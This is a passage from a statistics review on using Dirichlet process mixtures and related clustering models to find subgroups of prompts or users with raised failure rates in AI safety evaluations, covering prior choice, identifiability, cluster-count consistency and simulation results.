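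Zeldow and colleagues use an enriched Dirichlet process, which has two levels. The upper level clusters patients by their regression coefficients, and the lower level divides each of these clusters into smaller clusters of patients with similar covariates. Patients with very different covariates can then share an upper-level cluster if their outcomes depend on those covariates in the same way. Zeldow and colleagues apply the model to continuous laboratory values measured over time. One patient's measurements carry more information than a single record of whether an AI system's response was unsafe.

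Clustering by effects makes it harder to tell which users a cluster contains. In the non-hierarchical version of hdpGLM, the prior probability that a case belongs to a cluster doesn't depend on its covariates. The fitted model can identify cases that respond badly to long conversations, but it doesn't describe those users, and before a new user's first outcome it can give only the overall cluster weights. A profile regression cluster comes with a description, such as mostly medical questions in Swahili, and the model can use a new user's attributes to estimate that user's cluster. With hdpGLM, evaluators have to read the transcripts in a suspicious cluster and look for a shared feature that the test didn't record.

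## What theory says about the number of clusters

The prior of a Dirichlet process mixture favours some numbers of clusters over others. How much test results can correct the prior depends on the number of slices, the number of attempts per slice and how well the model fits the results.

### The expected number of clusters

Adding up the Chinese restaurant process's probabilities of opening a new cluster gives the expected number of clusters among J units:

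E(K_J | α) = Σ α/(α + i − 1), summed over i = 1, …, J.

The later terms are close to α/i, so the expected count grows roughly like α log J:

| α | 20 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 15.7 | 27.0 |

At α = 1, having fifty times as many units only doubles the expected number of clusters. The choice of α affects this number more. An analyst who is unsure of α can put a prior on it, so that the data help determine it. The usual prior is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), with mean a/b.

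### Calibrating the prior on α

Many analysts use Gamma(1, 1) by default. Lee calculates that for 100 units this prior implies about 4.8 clusters and a 59% chance that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a component with more than half the population. The 59% is easy to check. Averaging (1 − t)^α, the earlier formula for a component with more than a fraction t of the population, over the gamma prior gives

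[b/(b − log(1 − t))]^a.

With a = b = 1 and t = 1/2, the result is 1/(1 + 0.693) = 0.59. This is higher than the 0.50 at a fixed α of 1, because the prior also allows much smaller values of α.

Lee proposes starting from the number of clusters instead. The analyst states how many clusters to expect among the J units and how uncertain that number is, and Lee's software finds the a and b that give the number of clusters this mean and variance. The analyst then checks what the prior implies about component sizes. If a random unit has more than a 40% chance of belonging to a majority component, Lee's procedure looks for a compromise that brings the chance closer to 25%.

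The check matters because a prior can imply a reasonable number of clusters but unreasonable cluster sizes. For 50 units, Gamma(1.60, 1.22) implies about five clusters and a 49% chance that a random unit belongs to a component with more than half the total weight. Evaluators who expected five groups of similar size would not want this prior. They can't fully solve the problem by adjusting a and b, because a Dirichlet process with few expected clusters tends to have one dominant component.

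Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, object to any prior on α that depends on the number of units, because it applies at only one sample size and an analyst would have to replace it whenever more data arrived. They recommend basing the prior on the component weights, which don't depend on the sample size.

Lee replies that many studies fix the number of units by design, so it makes sense to ask how many clusters to expect among those units. Lee accepts that the objection is especially relevant when units accumulate or several data sets share one α. By that standard, evaluators could use a count-based prior for a benchmark with 20 fixed slices, but would need a weight-based prior for a monitoring system that keeps adding languages and topics.

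Vicentini and Jermyn also warn against gamma priors with a and b close to zero, which some analysts choose because they look noncommittal. As a and b approach zero, the prior probability of a single cluster approaches 1. Under Gamma(0.01, 0.01), the formula above gives a 94% chance that a random unit belongs to a component with more than 99% of the population. An analyst using this prior to search for hidden subpopulations would therefore start out nearly certain that there are none.

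### How many failure rates the attempts can identify

A model is identifiable if no two explanations, apart from relabelled versions of the same one, give every possible test result the same probability.

The previous section showed that finding two groups takes at least three attempts per question. The same counting applies to K components with different failure rates, which have K unknown rates and K − 1 free weights, or 2K − 1 unknowns in total. N independent attempts per unit give N + 1 possible failure counts, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the data provide only N free numbers. Identifying K components therefore takes at least 2K − 1 attempts per unit. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Teicher (1961) with proving that 2K − 1 attempts are also enough, and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites Blischke (1964) for the same condition.

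Single attempts without covariates therefore reveal no clusters, and five attempts reveal at most three. Slices with 50 attempts could in principle reveal 25, so the limit mainly affects models that cluster individual questions.

In the earlier example, 5% of the questions failed 40% of the time and the rest 2.1% of the time. With two attempts per question, the distribution of results would be exactly the same if 10% of the questions failed 28.8% of the time and the rest 1.2% of the time. *Mixtures of Experts Models* describes how this gives the likelihood a ridge of almost equally good parameter values. The prior then largely determines where on the ridge the posterior concentrates.

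A third attempt makes the two explanations distinguishable in principle, but meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Out of 1,000 questions, about 3.2 would fail all three times with the smaller group and about 2.4 with the larger group, so a real test of that size could hardly tell the two explanations apart.

A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, so no fixed number of attempts is enough to identify it completely. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that identifiability may fail when the number of distinct rates has no limit. With N attempts per unit, the results determine only the averages of θ, θ², …, θ^N over the population, so the posterior relies on the prior for any finer detail of the distribution.

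The 2K − 1 rule also assumes that attempts on the same unit are independent once its component is known. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, study language models that rate the same item several times, where this assumption fails. They add one unknown parameter for the correlation between an item's ratings. Three ratings are then no longer enough to identify two classes, and four can still leave two different solutions. Five are enough for almost all parameter values, unless the correlation is perfect, in which case repeating the rating adds no information.

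### What covariates add

Covariates can make up for a lack of repeated attempts. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) reports a condition from Follmann and Lambert (1991) for mixtures of logistic regressions whose components differ only in their intercepts. A covariate with q distinct values identifies up to √(q + 2) − 1 components, even with single attempts. For a yes-or-no covariate this gives one component, which agrees with the argument in the previous section. Seven distinct values are enough for two components and 14 for three, and conversation length easily has that many.

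Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, prove that single attempts can identify any finite number of components with different covariate effects. The result holds if the covariates vary continuously around zero, no component has coefficients that are all zero, and no two components have exactly opposite coefficients. Opposite coefficients are excluded because the logistic function is symmetric. If half of all users have coefficients β and half have −β, their two failure probabilities always add up to 1, so the average is 50% whatever the covariates are and the results look like coin tosses.

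The theorem doesn't directly cover an intercept, which is constant, or attributes such as language, which don't vary continuously. Most safety tests have both.

Repeated attempts are a safer basis for inferring subpopulations. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) proves that a mixture of binary regressions is identifiable if there are at least three repetitions per individual and the components' coefficient vectors point in different directions.

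### Why the posterior count doesn't converge

Even if a model is identifiable, its posterior may not concentrate on the right number of clusters. When the data come from a finite mixture with t components, a model is consistent for the number of components if the posterior probability of exactly t clusters approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed α lack this property. The theorem covers many component types, including normal and binomial, so it applies to the count model for slices.

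Miller and Harrison trace the problem mainly to the sizes of the clusters, rather than to the prior expected number of clusters, which grows like α log J. Suppose that all J slices have the same failure rate. Compare the single cluster with the J partitions that split off one slice and keep the others together. Each of these partitions has α/(J − 1) times the prior probability of the single cluster. This ratio shrinks as J grows, but the number of such partitions grows too, so their combined prior odds relative to the single cluster are αJ/(J − 1), which approaches α rather than zero.

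The data don't remove this possibility either. Splitting off slice i multiplies the probability of the results by

m(yᵢ) / p(yᵢ | other slices),

where m(yᵢ) is the probability of its failures under the base distribution and p(yᵢ | other slices) is their probability if it shares a rate with the rest. The factor is below 1 for a typical slice but can be far above 1 for an unusual one. For binomial counts, its average over the slices approaches 1 as J grows, so the posterior odds in favour of splitting off some slice approach α. At α = 1, the posterior probability of a single cluster therefore can't stay above one half.

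Splits into larger groups lower it further. The prior odds of splitting off some group of k slices are about α/k, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In a shorter paper, *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), Miller and Harrison use such a series to prove a stronger result. For data from one normal distribution with a known variance, the posterior probability of one cluster, which is the correct number, falls to zero.

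The theorems leave open how many extra clusters appear and how large they are. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, answers both questions for finite mixtures of smooth, continuous components that differ only in location. If α is fixed and large enough, the posterior number of clusters grows in proportion to α log n for n observations, as it does under the prior. But nearly all observations belong to K large clusters, one for each true component, and the share outside them shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Ascolani therefore considers the posterior clustering close to the truth and thinks the number of clusters is an odd summary of it.

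This is reassuring for someone who wants to describe the main groups, but less helpful to an evaluator looking for a rare dangerous group, since ignoring small clusters could remove that group too. Miller and Harrison also point out that an analyst who prunes clusters is no longer using the original model, and it isn't clear which model would justify the result.

### A prior on α

Analysts usually estimate α instead of fixing it. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a prior on α can make the posterior number of clusters consistent in cases where it is inconsistent for every fixed α.

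With a fixed α, the prior odds of one extra cluster contain a constant factor α. Putting a prior on α replaces this factor with the average of α given the current number of clusters. If a large sample contains only a few clusters, α is probably small, so the average shrinks roughly like 1/log n. If the count is consistent, the posterior for α concentrates at zero.

The theorem has strict conditions:

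- The components have the same known shape, differ only in location and have positive density only on a bounded interval.
- The intervals for different components don't overlap at all, a condition that Ascolani and colleagues call complete separation. It holds automatically if there is only one component.
- The prior on α behaves like a power of α near zero and has a sufficiently thin upper tail. A uniform prior on a bounded range qualifies, but a gamma prior needs a high enough rate b.

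Failure counts don't satisfy the first two conditions. Slices with true failure rates of 3% and 20% can both produce any number of failures from 0 to 50, so their distributions overlap. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a prior on α solves the problem for safety tests.

The consistency proof may also require an unattractive prior. In an example with one uniform component, Ascolani and colleagues prove consistency for gamma priors with a rate of at least 38. Gamma(1, 38) has a mean of about 0.026 and implies an expected 1.1 or so clusters among 20 units. The proof doesn't show that such a high rate is necessary, but it doesn't come close to covering Gamma(1, 1).

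The correction is also slow. Between 20 and 1 million units, 1/log n falls by a factor of less than five.

### A prior on the number of components

A more direct solution is to give K a prior. A mixture of finite mixtures draws K from a distribution such as a Poisson shifted to start at 1, then draws K weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution and one parameter for each component. Chaumeny and colleagues cite Nobile's 1994 proof that the posterior on K converges to the true number of components if the mixture is identifiable, the components are continuous and the model uses the correct family of components.

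The Dirichlet process gives small clusters much more prior probability than the finite mixture does. Suppose 1,000 units form two clusters. Under a Dirichlet process, the prior probability that one of them contains only a single unit is 13%. Under a finite mixture with K = 2 and all divisions of the weight equally likely, it is 0.2%. As the number of units n grows, this probability falls like 1/n under the finite mixture but only like 1/log n under the Dirichlet process.

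Miller and Harrison found that a well-constructed sampler for a mixture of finite mixtures is nearly identical to one for a Dirichlet process mixture, so computation isn't a strong reason to prefer the Dirichlet process. An evaluator who believes in a small fixed number of user types therefore has a good reason to choose the finite version. Assuming infinitely many components is more plausible if new types keep appearing as a test covers more languages and topics.

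### When the components have the wrong shape

Consistency for a mixture of finite mixtures depends on specifying the shape of the components correctly. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) show that if the shape is wrong, then under the conditions of their theorem the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow. The estimated number therefore diverges.

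This happens because a good fit may need more components than there are real groups. For example, one normal distribution can't match a skewed group, but a mixture of several can approximate it. More data make the remaining mismatch easier to detect, and the model removes it by adding components. One of the theorem's conditions is that mixtures of the assumed components can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes.

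Something similar can happen with slices, although the theorem for continuous data doesn't apply directly to counts out of 50, which take only 51 values. Suppose the true failure rates of ordinary slices vary smoothly around 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The number of failures in 50 attempts then has a variance of about 4.6, compared with 2.4 if every slice failed at exactly 5%. This excess could be chance in a few slices but is unmistakable in hundreds. A model whose clusters each have one exact rate can fit it only by adding clusters.

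A more realistic model lets failure rates vary within a cluster. Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial component with a beta-binomial one. Each item then has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around its cluster's average. This removes one cause of surplus clusters, but the beta distribution could still be the wrong shape.

### Related prompts and surplus clusters

Correlated errors can also create clusters. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues, 2025) studies the clustering of curves, each measured at many points. Analysts usually treat the measurement errors at different points as independent, although errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar.

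Iwashige and colleagues compare the Gibbs sampler's probability of opening a new cluster under this assumption with its probability under the correct model. For a fixed number of curves, the ratio goes to infinity as the number of measured points grows. The proof assumes that the curves are smooth and that the differences between clusters dominate the noise. If the assumed correlations are close enough to the true ones, the ratio goes to 1 instead.

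If a single disturbance makes a curve slightly too high over a whole stretch, a model that assumes independent errors treats every point there as separate evidence that the curve doesn't belong to its cluster. Iwashige and colleagues argue that for curves this can be a more immediate cause of surplus clusters than the prior on partitions.

Related prompts could have the same effect in a safety test, though this is an inference from the theorem, which isn't about prompts. Suppose a slice contains 50 prompts, with five paraphrases of each of 10 requests. In the extreme case, the five paraphrases of a request always succeed or fail together. If each request fails with probability 6%, there is a 12% chance that at least two requests fail, which gives 10 or more failures in the slice. With 50 independent prompts and the same failure rate, the chance of 10 or more failures is 0.07%.

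Among 20 such slices, the probability that at least one has 10 or more failures is 92%, compared with 1.3% under independence. With α = 1 and a uniform base distribution, if the other 19 slices form one cluster with a failure rate of 6%, the sampler puts a slice with 10 failures in its own cluster 56% of the time. An evaluator could then report two requests that failed by chance as a dangerous group.

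Real paraphrases don't always fail together, so the effect in an actual test depends on how correlated their results are. Evaluators can reduce it by modelling each family of paraphrases as a unit, or by giving each family its own random shift in the log odds of failure. A prior that favours fewer clusters doesn't address the cause.

### What the theorems leave open for a few dozen slices

Most of these results describe the limit as the number of units grows, and they can be a poor guide to a test with 20 or 30 slices. Suppose 20 slices of 50 attempts have between 0 and 6 failures each, as expected from a shared failure rate of 5%. At α = 1, the prior odds of splitting off one slice, relative to a single cluster, are 1.05 to 1. With a uniform base distribution, the posterior odds for a typical set of such results are about 0.2 to 1, far below the 1 to 1 they approach as the number of slices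 grows.

The odds approach that limit very slowly because the limit depends on counts that almost never occur. Under a uniform base distribution, each of the 51 possible counts contributes equally to the average used in the proof. At a failure rate of 5%, a slice has 9 or more failures less than once in 1,000 times, yet those counts make up 42 of the 51 contributions. Miller and Harrison's theorem therefore neither shows that a small test will produce many surplus clusters nor rules them out. Only simulations with known clusters can measure how often surplus clusters occur.

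Evaluators can often add attempts more easily than slices, and adding attempts has a different effect. Suppose two slices both have a true failure rate of 5% and an observed rate of 5%. With 100 attempts each, the results favour a shared rate by about 13 to 1, and with 10,000 attempts each, by about 130 to 1. If slices in the same group have identical failure rates, more attempts lead the model towards the correct partition of the tested slices.

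However, two slices are unlikely to have exactly equal failure rates. If their observed rates are 5% and 7%, 100 attempts per slice favour a shared rate by about 10 to 1, while 10,000 attempts favour separate rates by more than 400,000 to 1. With enough attempts, the model could correctly put almost every slice in its own cluster. Evaluators therefore need to decide how large a difference matters for safety, because the number of clusters doesn't show this.

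## Simulations in which the true clusters are known

In a simulation, researchers choose the true clusters, generate data from them and check what the model recovers. Lee's simulation comes closest to a safety test divided into slices. It has 100 sites, such as schools in a trial, each with a true effect and one noisy estimate of it. A site corresponds to a slice, and its effect corresponds to the slice's failure rate or covariate effect.

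### Informativeness and slice size

How much a model can learn from such estimates depends on their precision. Lee measures this by informativeness,

I = σ² / (σ² + s²),

where σ² is the variance of the true effects across sites and s² is the typical sampling variance of an estimate, calculated as the geometric mean of the squared standard errors. If I is close to 0, the estimates differ mainly because of sampling error. If it is close to 1, they differ mainly because the sites really differ.

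For failure rates, the sampling variance with n attempts per slice is about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average rate. Suppose the true failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Then σ² = 0.03² = 0.0009. With 50 attempts per slice, s² = 0.05 × 0.95/50 = 0.00095, so I is 0.49. The table also gives values for slices that differ less:

| Attempts per slice | I if true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points | I if it is 1 point |
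|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Lee's simulation uses I = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With a standard deviation of 3 points, these values correspond to about 13, 53 and 211 attempts per slice. Evaluators don't know the true variation before a test, but they can calculate I for several plausible amounts when deciding how many attempts to make.

Related prompts lower informativeness (I). If the 50 attempts are 10 requests with five perfectly correlated paraphrases each, as in the earlier example, I falls from 0.49 to 0.16.

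Estimating covariate effects requires much larger slices than estimating failure rates. In the earlier example of slices A and B, with 200 test cases each, the estimated effects of long conversations had standard errors of 0.65 and 1.06. If the true effects vary across slices with a standard deviation of 0.5, I is about 0.27, compared with 0.79 for failure rates that vary by 3 points at the same slice size.

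The formula is only a rough guide for very small slices because it describes the error only by its variance. With 20 attempts and a failure rate of 5%, 36% of slices have no failures, so the errors are far from normal.

### The prior and the number of clusters

Lee divided the 100 sites as evenly as possible among 5, 10 or 30 components with equally spaced means. Combined with the three levels of informativeness, this gave nine designs, with 200 simulated data sets for each. Lee fitted the same Dirichlet process mixture to every data set under five priors on α:

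- The default prior is Gamma(1, 1), which implies 4.8 expected clusters among 100 sites.
- The count prior has an expected number of clusters equal to the true number of components.
- The adjusted count prior is the same, unless a majority component would be too likely by Lee's 40% threshold. This changes it only in the five-component designs, where the expected number of clusters rises to 6.7.
- The weight prior gives a random site a 25% chance of belonging to a majority component and implies about 10 clusters.
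- The wide count prior aims at a uniform distribution of counts, with an average close to the true number. It missed this target by more than Lee's tolerance, so Lee uses it only for reference.

The table shows the average posterior number of clusters at I = 0.2, followed by the number at I = 0.8:

| Prior | 5 true components | 10 true components | 30 true components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.5 / 1.3 | 1.5 / 1.3 | 1.5 / 1.3 |
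| Count | 1.8 / 1.5 | 4.3 / 4.1 | 25.2 / 24.9 |
| Adjusted count | 3.0 / 2.7 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 25.2 / 24.8 |
| Weight | 3.4 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 3.1 |
| Wide count | 1.9 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

The default and weight priors stay the same across the three columns, and so do their results. The estimated number of clusters changes only where Lee changed the prior. Even with 30 true components, the default prior at I = 0.2 gave a posterior probability of about 72% that all the sites belonged to one cluster. With 10 or 30 true components, none of the 95% posterior intervals under this prior contained the true number.

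The count prior seems to do well with 30 components only because Lee set its expected number of clusters to the true number. In a separate experiment with 10 true components and I = 0.2, Lee varied the expected number. An expected number of 5 gave a posterior average of 1.51 clusters, 10 gave 3.41, and 20 gave 15.03. At I = 0.8 the averages were almost the same, at 1.35, 3.10 and 15.14. The average was also 3.41 for data from five components at I = 0.2 with an expected number of 10. These fits used a wider prior on the overall average effect than those in the table.

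The posterior depends on how certain the prior is as well as on its average. With 30 components, the count prior and the wide count prior both had an average of about 30 clusters, but at I = 0.2 their posterior averages were 25.2 and 3.6 clusters, respectively. The count prior practically excludes small values of α. The wide prior gives them more probability, so its posterior can move towards a single cluster.

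More precise estimates didn't solve the problem because Lee's components were close together. Neighbouring means were about 0.18 apart with five components and only 0.03 apart with 30, while the typical standard error was 0.5 at I = 0.2 and still 0.125 at I = 0.8. With this much error, equally spaced components merge into one broad distribution, which a single normal component can fit fairly well.

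Whether a model can find clusters therefore depends on more than informativeness. In the earlier example, where 90% of slices fail 3% of the time and 10% fail 20% of the time, 50 attempts per slice give an I of 0.74, slightly less than Lee's highest level. But the 17-point gap between the groups is three to seven standard errors, so they are much easier to separate than Lee's components. Evaluators need to consider the gaps between plausible groups as well as I.

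The posterior number of clusters was also below the prior expectation in almost every case, even when the expectation was correct or too low. One reason is probably that the base distribution allows component means to lie much further apart than the true effects did. Extra clusters then fit the data poorly on average, as they did under the uniform base distribution in the six-slice example. When Lee widened a related prior, the one on the overall average effect, from a variance of 0.01 to 100, the posterior number of clusters fell in all 45 combinations of design and prior, by 2.1 on average.

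Adding sites hardly helped. Under the default prior and I = 0.2, the average number of clusters stayed between 1.32 and 1.34 as the number of sites rose from 25 to 200. Dividing a test into more slices is therefore unlikely to reveal the groups if each slice contains few attempts.

Lee also tried designs in which one component contained 60 of the 100 sites. With five components, the default prior and I = 0.8, the posterior probability of a single cluster was 84% when the large component lay in the centre, but averaged 31% when its position varied across data sets. An off-centre majority skews the distribution, and a single normal component can't match that skew. This result is encouraging for safety testing, where the usual concern is a large group with a low failure rate and smaller groups with higher rates.

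### Why the estimates changed less than the clusters

The estimated effects depended far less on the prior. At I = 0.2, the average error of the individual estimates differed by at most 1.2% between the best and worst of the five priors. The error of the estimated distribution of effects differed by at most 6.9%. Lee measures this second error as the area under the squared difference between the estimated and true cumulative distributions.

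More informative data reduced the errors much more than the choice of prior did. When I rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the distribution error fell by 66–81% and the individual errors fell by about half, whichever prior Lee used. An evaluator who wants accurate failure rates for individual slices therefore gains more from extra attempts than from a better prior on α.

Lee's model lets effects vary within a component, so the estimates can be stable even when the partition isn't. One wide component can describe nearly the same distribution of effects as several adjacent narrow ones. A site's estimate combines its own data with that distribution, so the estimate hardly changes when the model divides the distribution into different components.

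The count model for slices lacks this flexibility because every slice in a cluster has the same failure rate. In the six-slice example, a single cluster gives every slice an estimate of about 8%, while the split gives estimates of 3.5% and 17.6%. Lee's stability result may therefore not carry over to this model. Evaluators could let failure rates vary within clusters, as the beta-binomial model does.

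Estimates can be stable across priors and still be inaccurate. At I = 0.2, the typical error of an individual estimate was about 0.234, only slightly lower than the 0.249 that would result from giving every site the true overall average. The five priors agreed largely because the data contained little information about any one site, so all of them pulled the estimates strongly towards the average.

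The prior most affected the extremes of the distribution of estimated effects. Lee compared percentiles of these estimates under the default and adjusted count priors. At I = 0.2, the median moved by 0.002–0.004 on average, while the 99th percentile moved by 0.025–0.037 and the 1st by 0.046–0.053. For failure rates, the upper end matters most because it contains the most dangerous slices.

Lee's suggested explanation, based on real data, is that a prior favouring more clusters groups extreme units with middle units less often. The extreme units' estimates are then pulled less toward the middle and stay closer to their observed values. Units near the middle have similar neighbours under either prior, so their estimates change little.

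Lee's method of calculating the percentiles also contributes. Partial pooling makes estimates less spread out than the true effects, so Lee stretched them away from their average. A change in the overall spread then moves each estimate in proportion to its distance from the average. With five components and I = 0.2, the estimated standard deviation was 2.7% larger under the adjusted prior. That alone would raise the 99th percentile by about 0.018, most of the actual average rise of 0.024.

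Estimates of this percentile were far too high under both priors, by similar amounts. The true value averaged 0.38, compared with estimates of 0.68 under the default prior and 0.70 under the adjusted one. Part of the error may come from Lee's design, in which the true effects end abruptly at the outermost components, whereas a fitted normal distribution has tails. Even so, evaluators who rank slices by such estimates could considerably overstate how dangerous the worst ones are.

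### Fits that failed to converge

Lee ran four chains for every fit. If the chains disagreed or contained too little independent information, Lee repeated the fit once with ten times as many iterations and excluded it if it failed again. The main comparison kept 8,607 of 9,000 fits. Lee planned 64,400 fits across all the experiments. Of these, 2,800 never started because the software couldn't calibrate the prior, and 4,449 failed to converge.

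The convergence failures were concentrated in certain designs. With 30 components and I = 0.2, all 200 fits converged under the default prior but only 167 under the count prior. With 200 sites and I = 0.8, between 30 and 93 of the 200 fits converged, depending on the prior and the number of components. Results for that design come from a minority of the data sets, which may differ from the rest.

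More informative data can therefore make sampling harder. Evaluators who collect more attempts to improve their estimates may also need to run the sampler for longer, and they should report failed fits.

### Four components and many observations

Chaumeny and colleagues studied data that contain much more information about the components. Each observation is a two-dimensional point drawn from one of four normal components, which have weights of 44%, 30%, 25% and 1%. The researchers generated 50 data sets with 500 observations and 50 with 10,000. Their prior on α was exponential with mean 1, which is the same as the Gamma(1, 1) prior that gave 1.5 clusters in Lee's simulation.

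With 500 observations, the posterior was highly concentrated on four clusters, the correct number. The three large components overlap, but they have different shapes as well as different centres. The rare component has only about five of the 500 points, but its centre is about seven units from any other, and no component has a standard deviation above about 1.7 in any direction. So a Dirichlet process mixture with a Gamma(1, 1) prior doesn't always miss clusters, and it can detect a rare group that is far enough from everything else. A slice with a somewhat raised failure rate is much harder to detect.

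With 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to add small extra clusters. In some data sets the most probable number of clusters was above four, particularly when the model also had to learn the priors on the components' parameters. A mixture of finite mixtures did this less. The overestimation is consistent with Miller and Harrison's theorem, but Chaumeny and colleagues describe it as limited at practical sample sizes.

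They also compared ways of reducing the sampled partitions to one. Using the variation of information removed the extra clusters, but limiting the search to partitions the sampler had visited tended to keep them, because those partitions already contained them. Some summaries greatly overestimated the number of clusters even with 500 observations and a finite mixture whose posterior was concentrated near four, so evaluators can't attribute every extra cluster to the Dirichlet process.

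### Components with the wrong shape

Chaumeny and colleagues then fitted a model with the wrong component shape to data sets of 10,000 observations. The model's components could be wide or narrow along each axis but couldn't tilt, and one of the true components was tilted. Analysts often restrict components this way to save computing time.

The variation of information now gave seven clusters in most data sets, for both the Dirichlet process mixture and the mixture of finite mixtures. In one example, four of the seven clusters together covered the tilted component. The summary method couldn't remove them because they were large and appeared consistently, unlike the small clusters that appear and disappear during sampling.

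The finite mixture's posterior was usually concentrated on a single number of clusters, but that number varied between data sets generated in the same way. A narrow posterior therefore doesn't mean that the number of clusters is right.

Chaumeny and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on 3,005 mouse cells, in which biologists had already identified seven cell types. The most probable number of clusters was eight under the more flexible model, using measurements of 10 genes. When the components couldn't tilt, it was 18 for the Dirichlet process mixture and 16 for the finite mixture.

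Although eight is close to seven, the clusters didn't match the cell types well. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement, was at most 0.38. A simulation or validation study that reports only the number of clusters can miss this failure. For a safety test, which slices or users the model grouped together matters more than how many groups it found.

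Chaumeny and colleagues suspect that a model that assumes the wrong cluster shape mostly splits true clusters and rarely mixes them, which keeps the results fairly interpretable. If that holds for safety tests, the model might report one dangerous group as several. But it could also split a large ordinary group and make its upper part look like a distinct population.

### Clusters of regression coefficients

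Ferrari tested hdpGLM on 2,000 simulated people in two clusters of equal size. The outcome was continuous and depended on three covariates. Only one coefficient differed between the clusters. It was 2.00 in one and −1.50 in the other.

The model found two clusters and estimated this coefficient as 1.96 in one and −1.53 in the other. The 95% interval contained the true value for seven of the eight coefficients, counting intercepts, and missed it by less than 0.01 for the eighth. The sampler used as many as 17 clusters at some point, but the final summary contained only the two real ones.

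This demonstration used one data set, and its clusters were easy to tell apart. The noise had a standard deviation of about 1. For a person whose covariate equals 1, the two clusters' predicted outcomes are 3.5 standard deviations apart, so an outcome at the centre of one cluster's prediction is about 460 times as likely under that cluster as under the other.

A yes-or-no outcome contains far less information. If the log odds of failure are 2.00 in one cluster and −1.50 in the other, the failure rates are 88% and 18%. A failure is then less than 5 times as likely in the first cluster as in the second, and a non-failure is about 7 times as likely in the second as in the first. Real safety tests usually have much lower failure rates, so most cases are non-failures that barely distinguish the clusters. Ferrari's result shows that the method can work, but not that 2,000 yes-or-no responses would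 be enough.

In simulations for the 2020 paper that introduced the model, Ferrari varied the number of clusters and let more than one coefficient differ between clusters. When the simulated data had no hidden groups, the average coefficients were indistinguishable from those of an ordinary regression. This is reassuring about the estimated effects, but it doesn't rule out surplus clusters, because a model can split one group into several clusters with nearly equal coefficients and still get the average right.

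### Simulated data that resemble the model

All these simulations use data that suit the model unusually well. Lee generated normal effects with normal errors of known size and fitted a mixture of normal distributions. Ferrari's demonstration used the same kind of regression to generate and fit the data. Chaumeny and colleagues changed the component shape, but note that they only made the fitted components less flexible and didn't try an entirely different family of distributions. Rare failures, paraphrased prompts and small slices could make performance worse than in these simulations.

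Lee's data always had at least five components, and Chaumeny and colleagues' data always had four, so neither simulation can measure how often the model reports several clusters when all slices have the same failure rate, or when the rates vary smoothly without forming groups. These false clusters matter as much to a safety team as missed groups, because each one takes time to investigate.

Evaluators can fill some of this gap by simulating their own test before running it. For 20 slices of 50 attempts, they could generate failures from a shared rate of 5%, from rates that vary smoothly around 5%, and from a mixture in which two slices fail 20% of the time. They would then fit the planned model, with its priors and summary method, to a few hundred data sets of each kind. They can estimate the false-alarm rate from how often the model reports a high-failure cluster in data sets without groups,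 and its power from how often it correctly identifies the two dangerous slices in the mixture data sets. If the test will include paraphrases, the simulated attempts should be correlated in the same way, because independent attempts would make both results look too good.

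## Applications to schools, clinical studies and voters

In real applications nobody knows the true clusters, but researchers can check whether a clustering stays much the same when the prior changes, and whether evidence outside the fitted data supports it. Project STAR, a class-size experiment in Tennessee, is especially useful for safety evaluators because its data have the same structure as a test divided into slices.

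### Class size in 79 schools

Project STAR randomly assigned kindergarten pupils to small or regular-size classes within each school. Lee used the records of 5,786 pupils to estimate the effect of small classes in each of 79 schools, in standard deviations of the pupils' test scores. Lee then clustered the 79 effects. A school corresponds to a slice, and its small-class effect to a covariate effect.

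On average, small classes raised scores by 0.194 standard deviations (95% interval 0.097 to 0.291). The estimates for single schools were much less precise. Informativeness was 0.107, about the same as for slices of 50 attempts whose true failure rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In a simple normal model, informativeness is also the weight that partial pooling gives to a typical unit's own estimate. A school with an observed effect of 1.00 would therefore get an estimate of 0.194 + 0.107 × (1.00 − 0.194) = 0.28.

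For illustration, Lee assumed that about five clusters were likely and gave an 80% probability to a number between two and eight. The count prior matched the expected five, but it gave a random school a 51% chance of belonging to a component with more than half the population. The adjusted count prior lowered this chance to 38.5% and raised the expected number of clusters to 6.2. The table compares both with the default Gamma(1, 1) prior:

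| Prior | Expected clusters before the data | Average number after the data | Probability of one cluster before the data | Probability of one cluster after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.6 | 1.96 | 18% | 56% |
| Count | 5.0 | 3.12 | 4% | 20% |
| Adjusted count | 6.2 | 4.47 | under 1% | 6.4% |

Lee reports all these figures except the prior probabilities of a single cluster, which follow from averaging the Chinese restaurant process over each prior on α.

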